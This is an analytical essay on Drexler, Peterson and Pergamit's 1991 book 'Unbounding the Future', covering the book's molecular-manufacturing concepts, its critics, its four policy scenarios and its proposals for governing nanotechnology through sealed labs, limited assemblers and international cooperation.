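# "Unbounding the Future" (1991) and the case for governing nanotechnology in advance

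## What is "Unbounding the Future", and what technology did it foresee?

*Unbounding the Future: The Nanotechnology Revolution* (1991) is a popular science book by K. Eric Drexler and Chris Peterson, with Gayle Pergamit, about molecular manufacturing, a way of building large products by placing molecules under precise mechanical control. The technology did not exist in 1991 and still does not. Most of the book's thirteen chapters explain how it might work and what people could do with it; the last three cover its limits, accidents and deliberate abuse, and public policy. Drexler explains in the preface that he wrote so far ahead because he did not want decisions about a powerful technology to fall by default to a few specialists, or to politicians acting in haste after an event like the launch of Sputnik.

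### The authors and the Foresight Institute

Drexler began work on the idea at MIT in 1977, published a first technical paper on it in 1981, and introduced it to general readers in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*. Peterson, his wife at the time, had a chemistry degree from MIT and later coined the term "open source software". Pergamit's contribution is less clear. The title page lists her only after the word "with", but all three hold the copyright, and Drexler's preface calls both Peterson and Pergamit his coauthors. He writes there that he would never have written such a book alone because he leans toward the abstract, and he credits them with "clothing the bones of technology in the flesh of human possibilities". The book's many domestic stories may well owe a good deal to them, but the remark doesn't attribute specific passages to either.

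I found little about Pergamit outside this book. *Christine L. Peterson*, a biography from the Bootstrap Institute (2000), calls Pergamit her "partner" and names a second book they wrote together, *Leaping the Abyss*, about a method of group problem-solving. A profile of Peterson by SVOD dates that book to 1997. Kirkus Reviews described Peterson and Pergamit as collaborators on *Engines of Creation*, but the Foresight Institute's history names only Drexler as its author.

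Drexler and Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, in the year *Engines* appeared. According to the same history, they meant it to advance both the technologies in the book and strategies for avoiding careless or malicious misuse. According to the 1991 book, Drexler chose to publish largely because he feared living in a world that rushed into the technology blindly. Foresight's two aims conflict a little, since the people warning the public were also the people who most wanted the technology built. Its first research conference, in 1989, brought together scientists from different disciplines who were working toward molecular control, mostly without knowing of one another.

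Stewart Brand, editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog* publications, came up with the idea for that conference and also wrote the book's foreword. He had followed Drexler's work since 1975 and sat on Foresight's board of advisers, so he was sympathetic. He expected a "careful carnival", a rush of self-accelerating inventions whose side effects would collide. To prepare for it, he proposed scenario planning, which he knew from part-time work helping multinational corporations think about their future. He wrote that futurists soon learn they can neither predict the future correctly nor force it in a chosen direction. They can instead write several sharply different stories of how things might go, propose a strategy for each, and test stories and strategies against one another until the stories are plausible and people can check them against real events. This process is supposed to produce strategies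 that hold up across many futures.

Brand made one forecast, that the technology would come "in our lifetimes". The opening chapter, *Looking Forward*, goes about as far, calling molecular manufacturing "almost inevitable". This seems at odds with the modesty about prediction, and *Unbounding the Future* responds with the analogy of a horse race, in which nobody can say which horse will win, but one will. Likewise, it argues, some technology that controls matter thoroughly will beat those that control it crudely, though the route to it is uncertain. How far a reader should accept this argument depends on exploratory engineering, the book's term for reasoning from known physics and chemistry to machines that nobody can yet make.

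### Assemblers, replicators and falling costs

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid and letting them collide. The chapter *Bottom-Up Technology* compares this to putting the parts of a model car in a box and shaking it. The book's central machine, the assembler, is a proposed molecular machine that would instead guide chemical reactions to build structures piece by piece. The book describes it as a factory robot's arm shrunk to microscopic size and steered by a computer. The arm would press a molecular tool loaded with a few atoms against the workpiece, a chemical reaction would bond the atoms at the chosen spot, and the arm would then take a fresh tool.

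Heat makes molecules jiggle, and a floppy arm would put atoms in the wrong place, so the proposed arm is short and thick. *Unbounding the Future* estimates that it could perform about a million operations per second, with as few as one error in a trillion. Small arms would build blocks of about a million atoms, and larger arms would join those blocks together. If each stage combined a thousand pieces from the stage before, it would take ten stages to get from molecules to a car.

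One assembler working alone would never make anything large enough to hold, so the book turns to replicators, machines that can build copies of themselves. The design in the sixth chapter, *Working with Nanotechnology*, contains about a billion atoms. One arm placing a million atoms per second would take about 17 minutes to assemble them, but the design has more than one arm, and *Unbounding the Future* puts the copying time at under a quarter of an hour. At that rate, a single replicator could go through forty doublings in ten hours, producing a little over a trillion machines.

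That number has attracted a lot of attention, but "Unbounding the Future" treats the replicator as a thought experiment and a way to make the first equipment. Once replicators had produced enough of it, manufacturers would discard them for specialized machines, which work faster and use less energy. Ralph Merkle, then a computer scientist at Xerox, points out in the book that a general-purpose machine shop could make nails, but manufacturers use nail-making machines instead. According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler later went further and gave up the idea of swarms of microscopic assemblers in favor of a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven.

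Someone would still have to build the first assembler without the help of another. *The Threshold of Nanotechnology* tells a story of two invented universities. Researchers at the first fix a molecular gripper to the tip of an atomic force microscope, which can move a fine point with atomic accuracy. They wash in reactive molecules to use as tools and build a structure one bond at a time. Each step takes seconds, and the machine can string together 10,000 to 100,000 steps, whereas protein chemists of the 1980s struggled to manage a hundred. But making a single molecule ties up equipment as expensive as a car for hours or days.

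Chemists at the rival university instead produce crude assemblers in bulk. These work no faster, and an operator has to change the surrounding liquid for every step, but trillions of them work at once, so output at the same cost rises by a factor of 10^15. Researchers then use the crude machines to build better ones, with several grippers and with flashes of light in place of the liquid baths. Less than a decade later in the story, people can make almost anything.

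The economic argument in *The Spiral of Capability* has the same circular shape. Suppose a kilogram of product needs one dollar of raw material and four dollars of electricity, at 1991 prices. That product could be solar-cell paint for roads, which the authors estimate would generate power at less than a twentieth of the original electricity price. Cheap power would make it practical to take carbon from the air, at roughly a twentieth of the original cost of materials. The five-dollar kilogram would then cost about 25 cents, and so would the next batch of paint. The calculation leaves out design, regulation and insurance, whose costs the authors say cannot be predicted. It also assumes cheap equipment, which is possible only if the machines can make more machines.

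### The other nanotechnology

Little of this resembles what companies now sell as nanotechnology. *Unbounding the Future* warned in 1991 that some researchers had begun to attach "nano-" to any small-scale laboratory technique. By the time *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) surveyed the field, the looser meaning prevailed. Mainstream nanotechnology was largely materials science, which meant grinding or rearranging a substance at the scale of billionths of a meter, where it may behave differently, and putting the result into sunscreen, paint, stain-resistant clothing or tennis equipment. Drexler complained that if waterproof coatings counted, the word had become "almost meaningless". He began saying "molecular manufacturing" or "molecular nanotechnology" instead. The later Foresight Guidelines use the second term, shortened to MNT.

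Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that looked into the subject, made a useful distinction between working with very small structures and programming the manufacture of objects large enough to see. Nanomaterials, folded DNA and scanning microscopes all involve very small structures, and some involve exact placement of atoms, but none of them lets an operator program the manufacture of visible objects.

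### Where the technology stands

*Unbounding the Future* gives no date for the technology, but it suggests a rough timescale. Drexler's preface compares the idea's standing to that of a Moon flight in 1950, nineteen years before Apollo 11. The final chapter, *Policy and Prospects*, sets its four scenarios of how the world might receive the technology in "perhaps, the next ten to twenty years", which means between 2001 and 2011. The book says that the scenarios are not predictions, and elsewhere that the technology was "still many years away". Even so, that period ended fifteen years ago and nobody has built an assembler. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a sympathetic anniversary article, calls the molecular factory "a long-term goal".

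The first steps, however, have begun to resemble the book's story. In 1989 physicists at IBM spelled out the company's initials by positioning 35 xenon atoms on a surface, which showed impressive control but built no machinery. Recent work aims at chemical bonds. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), including Merkle, mentioned earlier, presented a microscope method developed at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this kind of microscope to build carbon structures on silicon, as described in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. In mechanosynthesis, as the term is used here, position and orientation direct the formation of a bond, without help from heat, light or electronic excitation. *Towards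 Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports using molecular tools both to add and to remove atoms. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have also developed an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

This is recognizably an early version of the method used at the first fictional university. The fictional machine performs at least 10,000 steps in a row. The real experimenters used the simplest approach, straight up and down, added carbon two atoms at a time, and left more complex arrangements to future work. Cowie and colleagues still describe complete control over placement and bonding as "a central challenge".

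### Could it work at all?

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. In 1999 he told a congressional subcommittee that molecular manufacturing was "just a dream" and that simple facts of nature would prevent it from becoming real. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a reaction involves many neighboring atoms, so controlling it would take many tiny fingers. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he wrote, they would be too fat to fit in the space and would stick to whatever they picked up.

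Drexler and his allies called this criticism a straw man, which was a reasonable reply for the 1991 design. The assembler in the book brings a reactive molecule to a chosen place and lets it react there, rather than gripping single atoms with fingers. Drexler also made a broader argument from biology. Enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machinery) already make atomically precise structures, so if such structures were impossible, he wrote, life would be impossible too.

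A reader might fairly say that living cells are the best argument for the molecular factory, but that they support it less than the book needs. "Unbounding the Future" itself calls the factory "different in every detail" from a cell. Cells are soft, wet and full of drifting molecules, while the mature factory is rigid and contains no loose molecules. Life proves that molecular machines can exist, but not that stiff, dry ones can run a million operations per second with one error in a trillion, and the promise of cheap abundance depends on roughly that level of performance.

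The evidence for those machines is mostly calculation, which Drexler set out in detail in a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Jacob, 2024) found that the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turn out slower or weaker than Drexler suggested, and that experimenters had published only a handful of relevant results. Keiper gave a fair summary in 2003, when he wrote that no critic had a rock-solid proof of impossibility and that nobody knew how to make an assembler. A National Research Council committee that later studied the question for Congress could not settle it by calculation either. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 count against the view that positioned chemistry is hopeless, but they leave open the questions of speed, bulk production and self-copying. *Unbounding the Future* reports a clear "consensus" among those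 who had taken the time to examine the facts, but this claim deserves some suspicion because it excludes the doubters by definition.

### How reviewers received the book

Reviewers at the time criticized the storytelling more than the physics. Kirkus Reviews thought the technical descriptions were so oversimplified that they might put off anyone with more than a high-school education, but praised the ethical discussion and called the book "important and provocative". The Publishers Weekly (1991) reviewer was harsher, saying that scenarios made up two-thirds of the book, that most of them were "cloying", and that the book was a "premature sequel", but agreed that preparing the public was a sound purpose.

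The most searching review appeared in November 1992 in *The Freeman*, the magazine of the free-market Foundation for Economic Education. The reviewer liked the book and expected that a second industrial revolution might begin within the decade. But he complained that the book neglected what would happen to poor countries once rich ones no longer needed their labor or raw materials. He also thought it dealt with accidents far better than with abuse. It acknowledged that strict controls on research would drive it underground or abroad, yet still relied on international regulators to slow the spread of weapons. He called the hope of stopping these weapons "hopelessly naive", because Iraq had hidden much of a sprawling nuclear program and these weapons could be made in a space smaller than a high school science lab.

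## Why did the authors want early public debate rather than a ban or an open race?

*Unbounding the Future* bases most of its political argument on the belief that strict controls would push research underground or abroad. Drexler and his coauthors argue for this belief in chapter 12 and illustrate it in chapter 13 with stories, which are the easier introduction.

### The future most people expected

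The scenarios in *Policy and Prospects* start from what newspapers and respected analysts took for granted around 1991, which the authors call Ordinary Expectations. In this view, technology hardly changes for fifty years. Computers get much faster but have few important effects. Analysts forecast carbon dioxide levels by assuming that most energy will still come from fossil fuels, and the cost of an aging population by assuming that productivity will stay about the same. More countries learn to launch satellites and build nuclear weapons. As the Soviet threat fades, the alliances among democracies loosen and trade quarrels grow. In the long run, pollution and scarce resources stop growth, and countries go to war over the resources that are left.

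"Unbounding the Future" treats a poor and polluted mid-century as very unlikely, because molecular manufacturing would remove the shortages behind it. The book uses the first five to ten years of that scenario as the backdrop for four stories about how primitive assemblers might arrive.

### Four stories

In the story of uncritical enthusiasm, the public takes the technology seriously only once assemblers exist, and then welcomes it. AIDS deaths are mounting, forests are shrinking, and a peaceful decade has let many people forget that anyone might use the technology for harm. Environmentalists want to replace dirty industry, industrialists want productivity and poor people want wealth, so governments and companies rush to develop it. People in laboratories and hobby shops around the world use assemblers to build better assemblers. A flood of consumer products is followed by weapons. Finally,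 a military research group "with more cleverness than sense" builds a replicator that eats everything, killing everyone. *Unbounding the Future* calls this story absurd, because people had already published warnings and no free press since the 1960s had simply applauded a new technology.

The suppression story begins at the same moment, but with fear in place of hope. Environmentalists see the technology as another extension of the human power to do damage. Disarmament campaigners, who can influence only some governments, describe it as almost purely military to gain leverage. Threatened companies and unions join in, and after a few years legislatures pass laws against it. But researchers had already built assemblers and published the techniques before the debate became serious. Open research stops. Governments cannot tell whether their rivals have stopped too, and after years of hearing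 about the military potential, they set up secret programs. Extremist groups also try, because once a primitive assembler exists, the remaining work is mostly design, which can be done on a personal computer. Years later, destruction comes from a source that no democracy controls. The authors hope that "with luck" this story will also prove absurd.

The rivalry story unfolds without a campaign on either side. An isolated and defensive Japan builds the first molecular manipulator in a government laboratory, with help from large companies and without foreign researchers, and keeps the methods proprietary. The secrecy gives Japan only a short lead. A French laboratory soon succeeds with a different design, and an American team funded by the Defense Department follows a year later. Some early products are useful even at a hundred dollars per molecule, while designers plan for less than a trillionth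 of a dollar. Strategists are shaken by their war games because they keep finding ways for the leading power to strike first safely, and the defenses would come too late. None of the powers is especially hostile, but military planners have to consider what a rival could do as well as what it intends, and disputes over trade in obsolete goods undermine cooperation on the new ones. The story breaks off in mid-sentence, with negotiations and weapons development "neck and neck".

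*Unbounding the Future* does not call that scenario absurd. The scenario requires only ordinary commercial secrecy, not fools or fanatics, and the book's previous chapter describes an arms race in nanotechnology as "terrifying and to be avoided at almost any cost".

In the cooperation story, Europe, the United States and Japan still depend on one another's prosperity and have kept up their military ties. Researchers publish their results, so it hardly matters who reaches them first, and scientists in classified programs fall behind colleagues who share information freely. The officials who take the technology most seriously expect fewer fights over resources, so they look for cooperative solutions. The democracies jointly hold the lead. They tighten their Cold War export controls against the remaining dictators, and joint research lets them monitor one another. Some people propose a halt,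 but none has a credible way to achieve it. Health and wealth improve and the biosphere begins to heal, although some people suffer real losses.

*Unbounding the Future* concludes from its four stories that public opinion will shape policy. That is true in the stories of enthusiasm and suppression. But the stories of rivalry and cooperation differ mostly in the state of trade and alliances before anyone builds an assembler, and in the rivalry story serious public discussion grows without slowing the race. A reader could reasonably conclude that good relations among the rich democracies matter more than any amount of debate about nanotechnology.

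### The argument against suppression

The authors start the twelfth chapter's argument from the premise that someone will almost surely develop any fairly inexpensive technology with enormous commercial, medical and military uses. They admit that a halt would appeal to anyone who thinks human institutions too incompetent to handle such power, but they write that a different question should guide action: "Would attempts to stop make things better?" This seems right, because campaigners can decide to attempt a halt without being able to ensure that it succeeds.

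They then imagine increasingly successful campaigns for a ban. To win support, a campaign has to play down the civilian uses and emphasize the weapons. Moderate success moves research from public universities to corporate and military laboratories. Greater success moves it from companies into heavily classified programs, which even well-meaning governments fund for fear that someone else will get there first. A "truly amazing" success would close most of those programs and leave the field to the most repressive governments. The danger therefore grows as the campaign becomes more successful, unless it stops everyone. That would mean enforcing a ban in every industrial country, in Iran and Iraq, in the part of Colombia then under the Medellín drug cartel, and eventually in suburban garages in Pittsburgh.

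*Unbounding the Future* draws its evidence mainly from weapons and rockets. Nuclear weapons capability spread from one country to two in 49 months and to another three in the next fifteen years, although each bomb needs large quantities of exotic material. By the book's count, at least eight nations could launch satellites by 1991 and at least seven had detonated nuclear devices, and countries had very rarely given each other these abilities. Molecular research needs no material that exotic. Criminal chemists were already making designer drugs in secret, and in the 1980s someone built a scanning tunneling microscope, which senses individual atoms with a fine tip, for a high school science fair.

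The microscope is the weakest item on the list. Making images of atoms is much easier than doing chemistry with them one bond at a time, which specialist teams were still struggling to do in 2026. Still, the example does suggest that an inspector could learn little from finding such a microscope in a laboratory.

This argument is also in tension with the cooperation story, in which secrecy slows researchers down. If it does, driving the work into secret programs would delay it, and the authors say the chief purpose of regulation is to buy time. They could reply that delay helps only if somebody uses it to develop defenses, and that a ban would hold back the responsible people who might do so. That reply is reasonable, but it shifts the dispute from whether a ban would work to who would gain from the delay.

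### Why debate had to come before regulation

The authors did not think governments could agree on broad international rules until the technology existed and people could see its results. By then, the public might be hearing about it mainly from its enemies, as in the suppression story. The Afterword therefore argues for preparing public opinion before the technology arrives, because politicians can do only what opinion permits. The goal is politicians who "aren't forced to act like idiots" and a public that allows good decisions and makes bad ones politically damaging.

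Interest groups would have to prepare for public debate. The authors wanted environmental groups to decide in advance which applications they want and which abuses they fear. They wanted unions to work out how to soften job losses without holding down productivity, and arms control analysts to agree on policies that keep the peace. A union that has done this work is presumably less likely to join a campaign for a ban out of alarm. The authors thought it premature to draft regulations or lobby Congress, but "overdue" for organizations to include nanotechnology in their planning. They suggested that in some crucial later year, a few thousand people ready to write five letters each might save the world from a shortsighted bill.

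In an afterword to *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that starting research earlier leaves more time for debate. This helps explain how the same people could urge both caution and research. The argument holds if the early work goes slowly and in public, but an early start that set off a race between rivals would use up the extra time.

According to the law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), Drexler had also tried keeping quiet about the dangers at first. He stopped when he realized that other people could think of nanotechnology too, and he later found that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated its basic principles decades earlier.

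### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

The best-known case for stopping came from Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" for *Wired* (2000). Joy had enjoyed Drexler's books, but physicists had persuaded him that the technology might never work. In 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy reread *Engines of Creation*, found some of its safeguards naive, and now thought the breakthrough to assemblers would quite likely come within twenty years. He most feared self-copying machines and organisms, whether they came from nanotechnology, genetic engineering or robotics. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

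Joy agreed with Drexler that a race would be dangerous. Joy called it perhaps the greatest risk, because a race is so hard to end. But he drew the opposite lesson, and took as his model the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the United States would be safer if it did not create them. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. If Joy is right, one country's partial halt made that country safer, which the argument against suppression does not allow for.

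The precedent is narrower than Joy's proposal, however, because governments gave up a class of weapons but continued biological research. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a large secret weapons program, much as one would expect from the suppression story. Joy conceded that the new technologies would be harder to police because their commercial and military uses are hard to separate. He called for inspection on an unprecedented scale, an ethical code for scientists and new protection for trade secrets, and he expected strong resistance over the loss of privacy.

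Reynolds thought a ban would not work, for four reasons. It is hard to define what to ban. A law against assemblers alone would permit nearly all the research leading up to them, while a broader one would also cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Research is easy to conceal, because laboratories often build their own microscopes and need no enrichment plants or unusual chemicals. Officials would have to approve any work close to what was banned, which would slow legitimate science without stopping hidden research. And a ban that stopped 99.999 percent of research could still give a monopoly to the few rogue states that evaded it.

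He was almost as critical of leaving the field to the military. American law already treated some atomic information as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. In 1953 a prominent scientist who had left the atomic program asked the Atomic Energy Commission for an approved safe because he believed his private calculations would count as classified. The law forbade him to make the calculations or look at them because he had no security clearance, and officials thought he could never get one.

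Reynolds preferred modest regulation combined with open civilian research, as in early genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists called for a moratorium on experiments that might produce deadly microbes. Their colleagues generally observed it until a 1975 conference drew up detailed guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health turned into official rules for research it funded. Reynolds presents this as a success for self-regulation, but the moratorium was also a halt that worked. It was short, voluntary, limited to certain experiments, and requested by the researchers themselves. Reynolds allows that a similar pause on particular parts of nanotechnology might someday make sense.

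The arrangement worked so smoothly that Americans hardly discussed genetically modified products until the late 1990s, when the crops were already in the fields. Opponents then took the lead in the debate, a drawback that supports the case for starting it early.

### Is the technology inevitable?

Joy and Drexler disagreed about what to do, but both pictured a technology that would advance on its own. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Duguid (2001) called this technological determinism, which means predicting society's future by looking at technology alone. They gave examples of predictions that had failed. In 1940 a Caltech physicist, R. M. Langer, promised household uranium power and family nuclear rockets. In 1974 experts still expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Genetically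 modified food looked unstoppable until protesters, regulators and shoppers hindered it. Brown and Duguid added that nanotechnology still had no detailed route from simulations to working devices.

Drexler's side can answer that the premise in *Unbounding the Future* concerns inexpensive technologies with military uses. Nuclear bombs spread even though home reactors never arrived, and shoppers who refuse to buy modified corn do nothing to restrain a defense ministry. Still, thirty-five years have passed without an assembler. Calling a technology inevitable gives little indication of when it will arrive, and the urgency of the case depended a good deal on timing.

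Brown and Duguid did agree that planners should consult the public early, and they credited Drexler with raising the dangers as well as the benefits. Their reason was partly practical, since Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered corn, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn turned up in other crops. They also expected public argument to change what engineers built, whereas the Afterword mostly treats it as preparation for a technology already on its way.

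### What the nuclear record supports

*Unbounding the Future* draws a more one-sided conclusion than its figures support. They imply that five countries had nuclear weapons by about 1964, nineteen years after the first bomb, and at least seven by 1991. The spread slowed sharply, with perhaps two countries added in the next twenty-seven years, even as many more gained the skills to build a bomb.

Reynolds gives good reasons why controls on nuclear weapons would have helped. A nuclear program needs large, conspicuous plants, rare fissionable material and equipment that was specialized until recently. Even so, India, Pakistan and North Korea developed weapons programs. The record suggests that controls can slow a technology that has a bottleneck but may not stop a determined government. Molecular manufacturing may have no comparable bottleneck, which would make it harder to control than the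 bomb. But if the first assembler is much harder to build than the authors supposed, the equipment and expertise it requires might become a bottleneck.

"Unbounding the Future" relies on Cold War export controls in its account of cooperation and calls them imperfect but useful, so its authors did not really believe that control always fails. Their evidence counts against trying to stop all research everywhere, and it is more convincing when limited to that claim.

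### Could early debate be a waste of attention?

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to holding this sort of debate at all. He criticized arguments that begin with a mere possibility, such as molecular manufacturing within twenty to fifty years, and end with a duty, such as preparing now for global abundance, dropping the "if" along the way. He complained that enthusiasts confuse what the laws of physics allow with what engineers can build. He also argued that people have a limited capacity for ethical concern and should not waste it on "incredible futures" while present developments need attention. *Against nanoethics* describes this as the opportunity cost of worrying about something that may never happen. The technology researcher Armin Grunwald observed that if critics like Nordmann are right, large parts of nanoethics are misguided.

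Drexler and his coauthors had made a very similar point sixteen years earlier, writing in chapter 12 that alertness can be scarce and that people should not squander it on "trivial or illusory" problems. They and Nordmann disagree about whether molecular manufacturing is one of those problems. So far events support Nordmann, since anyone who prepared for assemblers by 2011 prepared much too early. But his sense of what was incredible was not reliable. Another of his examples was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's advice to consider the possibility of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, which looks sound nineteen years later. What Drexler and his coauthors proposed in 1991 was also fairly modest, as they wanted organizations to think and plan and explicitly put off new laws.

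Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, raises a more political difficulty. When people hear that everything will change, he argues, they also hear a threat that they had better brace themselves, and they may want to reclaim room for a genuine choice. *Unbounding the Future* gives them only part of that choice, because it treats the technology's arrival as settled and its consequences as open. The public may discuss how to use molecular manufacturing but hardly whether to have it. The authors would answer that no single country's public can decide that alone. This is plausible for a whole field of research, but less so for particular machines or experiments, as the biologists' moratorium showed.

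The eventual debate did not go as the authors had hoped. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of runaway self-replicating machines had hampered rational discussion and distracted people from research paths and strategic competition. Some of that fear came from his own writing. Joy's *Wired* essay had quoted the passage in *Engines of Creation* about replicators that could reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

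## What controls and international cooperation did they propose?

In *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler and his coauthors try to put the fear of runaway replicators in proportion. They separate accident (unintended harm by people of goodwill) from abuse (deliberate harm). They ask whether fallible people with normal purposes can use molecular manufacturing in a way that reduces harm, and answer with a clear yes, but they give only "an apprehensive maybe" on whether countries can keep the peace. They therefore want people to judge any policy first by how it would affect the long-term likelihood of serious abuse.

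*Unbounding the Future* predicts that ordinary accidents will become smaller and rarer. Its example is an oil spill in a future where people still ship crude oil. Molecular machines could clean the sand and the birds' feathers. Cheap equipment, stockpiled along the shipping routes, could scoop up the oil before it reached the shore, and tough, self-sealing hulls could keep it in the tanker. Better still, companies could refine the oil at the wellhead and send the fuel through deep tunnels. The book adds that people must generally have chosen technologies that made them safer, or they wouldn't be living longer. This argument is reasonable for accidents that people survive and learn from, but it offers no reassurance about an accident that destroys the biosphere, which the book discusses separately.

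### Could a replicator escape by accident?

The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces writers' worries about self-copying machines to the 1910s and credits Drexler's *Engines of Creation* with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular ones. In that book, Drexler warned that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". Five years later, *Unbounding the Future* argued that such an accident would take a great deal of deliberate work.

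"Unbounding the Future" describes a "Star Trek scenario", named after a television episode about runaway "nanites". Engineers build a device the size of a bacterium that can eat almost anything, survive outdoors and copy itself. They restrain it with a few safeguards, such as a clock that shuts it off, and one day the clock fails. The book compares this to wiring a house with dynamite and relying on a safety catch. The explosion might count as an accident, but the real mistake was installing the dynamite.

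"Unbounding the Future" also argues that designers would have little reason to make replicators able to live in the wild. A car that foraged for fuel in the forest would be harder to design than one that runs on gasoline, would cost more, and would have more parts to break down. Ralph Merkle makes a similar point about bacteria, which have to synthesize all twenty amino acids and many other compounds. That flexibility is extremely valuable in a hostile world, but a factory can supply its machines with ready-made parts. An industrial replicator would therefore probably float in a container of special chemicals, and the best chemicals would probably be uncommon in nature. The book turns this into a rule that would keep replicators from living in the wild: "Never make a replicator that can use an abundant natural compound as fuel."

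Copying errors are a worry because, at the book's error rate of one in a trillion, about one in a thousand replicators of a billion atoms each would contain a misplaced atom, or about a billion in a population of a trillion. But a misplaced atom would usually break something or make no difference, whereas living on leaves would require many new parts that work together. Bacteria acquire such abilities because they pass small changes on to their descendants and natural selection keeps the useful ones. The argument is therefore strongest for replicators that do not pass their flaws on to their copies.

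The rule also seems to conflict with the book's promise of cheap goods made from air and sunlight. *Unbounding the Future* answers that machines using abundant materials need not be replicators. Its example is Desert Rose Industries, an imaginary workshop in *Working with Nanotechnology*, where Carl and Maria can make almost anything in a space the size of a large living room. The workshop contains no self-replicating machines, and it isn't going to escape into the wild. I find the point about escape convincing, but if the workshop can make all the parts of a second workshop, its owners have something close to a replicator, only bigger and slower, which regulators would also have to worry about.

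Design rules do not restrain someone who wants to do harm. *Unbounding the Future* says that even armies would have negligible incentive to build a Star Trek replicator, but it also predicts that if anyone could build anything, somebody would eventually release a dangerous replicator, "if only out of sheer spite".

### Sealed labs and limited assemblers

Their domestic proposal is meant to make dangerous work very difficult while barely affecting legitimate work. They expect tight rules to drive research underground, so they suggest allowing nearly free experimentation but strictly controlling what leaves the laboratory.

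The experiments would take place in sealed assembler labs, an idea from *Engines of Creation*. A cubic micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimeter) has room for millions of molecular components, so a useful laboratory could be a few microns across, inside a wall one centimeter thick. That wall would be 10,000 times as thick as a one-micron device is long, equivalent to a 17-kilometer wall for a person 1.7 meters tall. A spark of static electricity could incinerate the device. Researchers could build anything inside, even something designed to be dangerous, but only information could get out. Someone in Texas could run experiments over a network in a Maine laboratory as secure and secret as a Swiss bank.

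*Unbounding the Future* says the centimeter wall would be "just as hard to penetrate" as the kilometers-thick one. The ratio of lengths doesn't prove this, since a machine built to take solids apart would dig better than a person, but a rough calculation supports it. Digging a tunnel one micron square through a centimeter of solid material would mean removing about 10^15 atoms. An arm that removed a million atoms per second, the rate at which the book's assembler places them, would need about thirty years, and few arms would fit in the tunnel.

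The sealed lab's weakness is that information can leave it. A customer could test a weapon design there and take the results home. Regulators might never find out, because the lab would have to keep its customers' work confidential and assure regulators only that nothing physical had left. The seal protects against escape, but it protects against abuse only if nobody outside has an assembler that will build the design.

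"Unbounding the Future" proposes limited assemblers, which would make only approved products and could not copy themselves. Once an experimental device passed inspection, people could make it cheaply on one of these machines. The products might include personal supercomputers, building materials and running shoes, and the main cost might be the designer's royalty. With so much available legally, few people would need an unrestricted machine. Merkle thought that self-replicating systems needed special regulation, but that ordinary laws would be enough for devices that cannot replicate.

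Limited assemblers could not copy themselves, so someone would have to make them with more capable equipment. Only a few manufacturers and laboratory operators would be allowed to own that equipment, and much would depend on how well inspectors watched them.

The closest modern parallel may be the trade in made-to-order DNA. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg says he thinks the screening of genes ordered online has to go beyond comparing orders with lists of known pathogens, and that benchtop machines for making DNA will need new safeguards too. Inspectors of molecular products would face the same difficulty with unfamiliar designs. They would also have to consider combinations, because *Unbounding the Future* warns that someone could assemble a dangerous replicator from other people's nanodevices, each of which might look harmless by itself.

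### Joint research and export controls

Domestic rules would be of limited use if another country ignored them. With molecular manufacturing, a government could go from a working weapons prototype to mass production in days, or develop programmable "germs". *Unbounding the Future* was more concerned about governments than about terrorists. It pointed out that nerve gas was not difficult to make, yet no terrorist had destroyed a city with it or credibly threatened to. Four years later, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The attack showed that a private group would try to use nerve gas for mass murder, but also that making the poison is much easier than killing a city with it.

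For arms control, "Unbounding the Future" relies mainly on joint civilian research. Scientists who work in the same program see what their colleagues are doing, so cooperation brings what the final chapter calls automatic "mutual inspection". This is a clever idea for a field without conspicuous factories, because a colleague can recognize suspicious work that a visiting inspector would miss. It reveals much less about secret programs elsewhere. The book predicts that secrecy will hold such programs back, but their scientists can read everything the open program publishes.

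The industrial democracies would also trade freely with one another, work together more closely, and keep critical technologies from reaching dictatorships. James C. Bennett, a technology entrepreneur quoted in the book, wanted enough control to stop the power-hungry without smothering development or creating "an overbearing international regime".

Openly published research is hard to keep from dictators. Sandberg recalls that in the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, and that its export controls largely failed because algorithms and code were easy to move. Designs for molecular machines would be just as portable. Governments might do better by controlling specialized equipment. Sandberg studied past attempts at bans and concludes that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one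 authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. On this reasoning, export controls might delay a country's first assembler but would do much less once assemblers were common.

### States that need nothing from anyone

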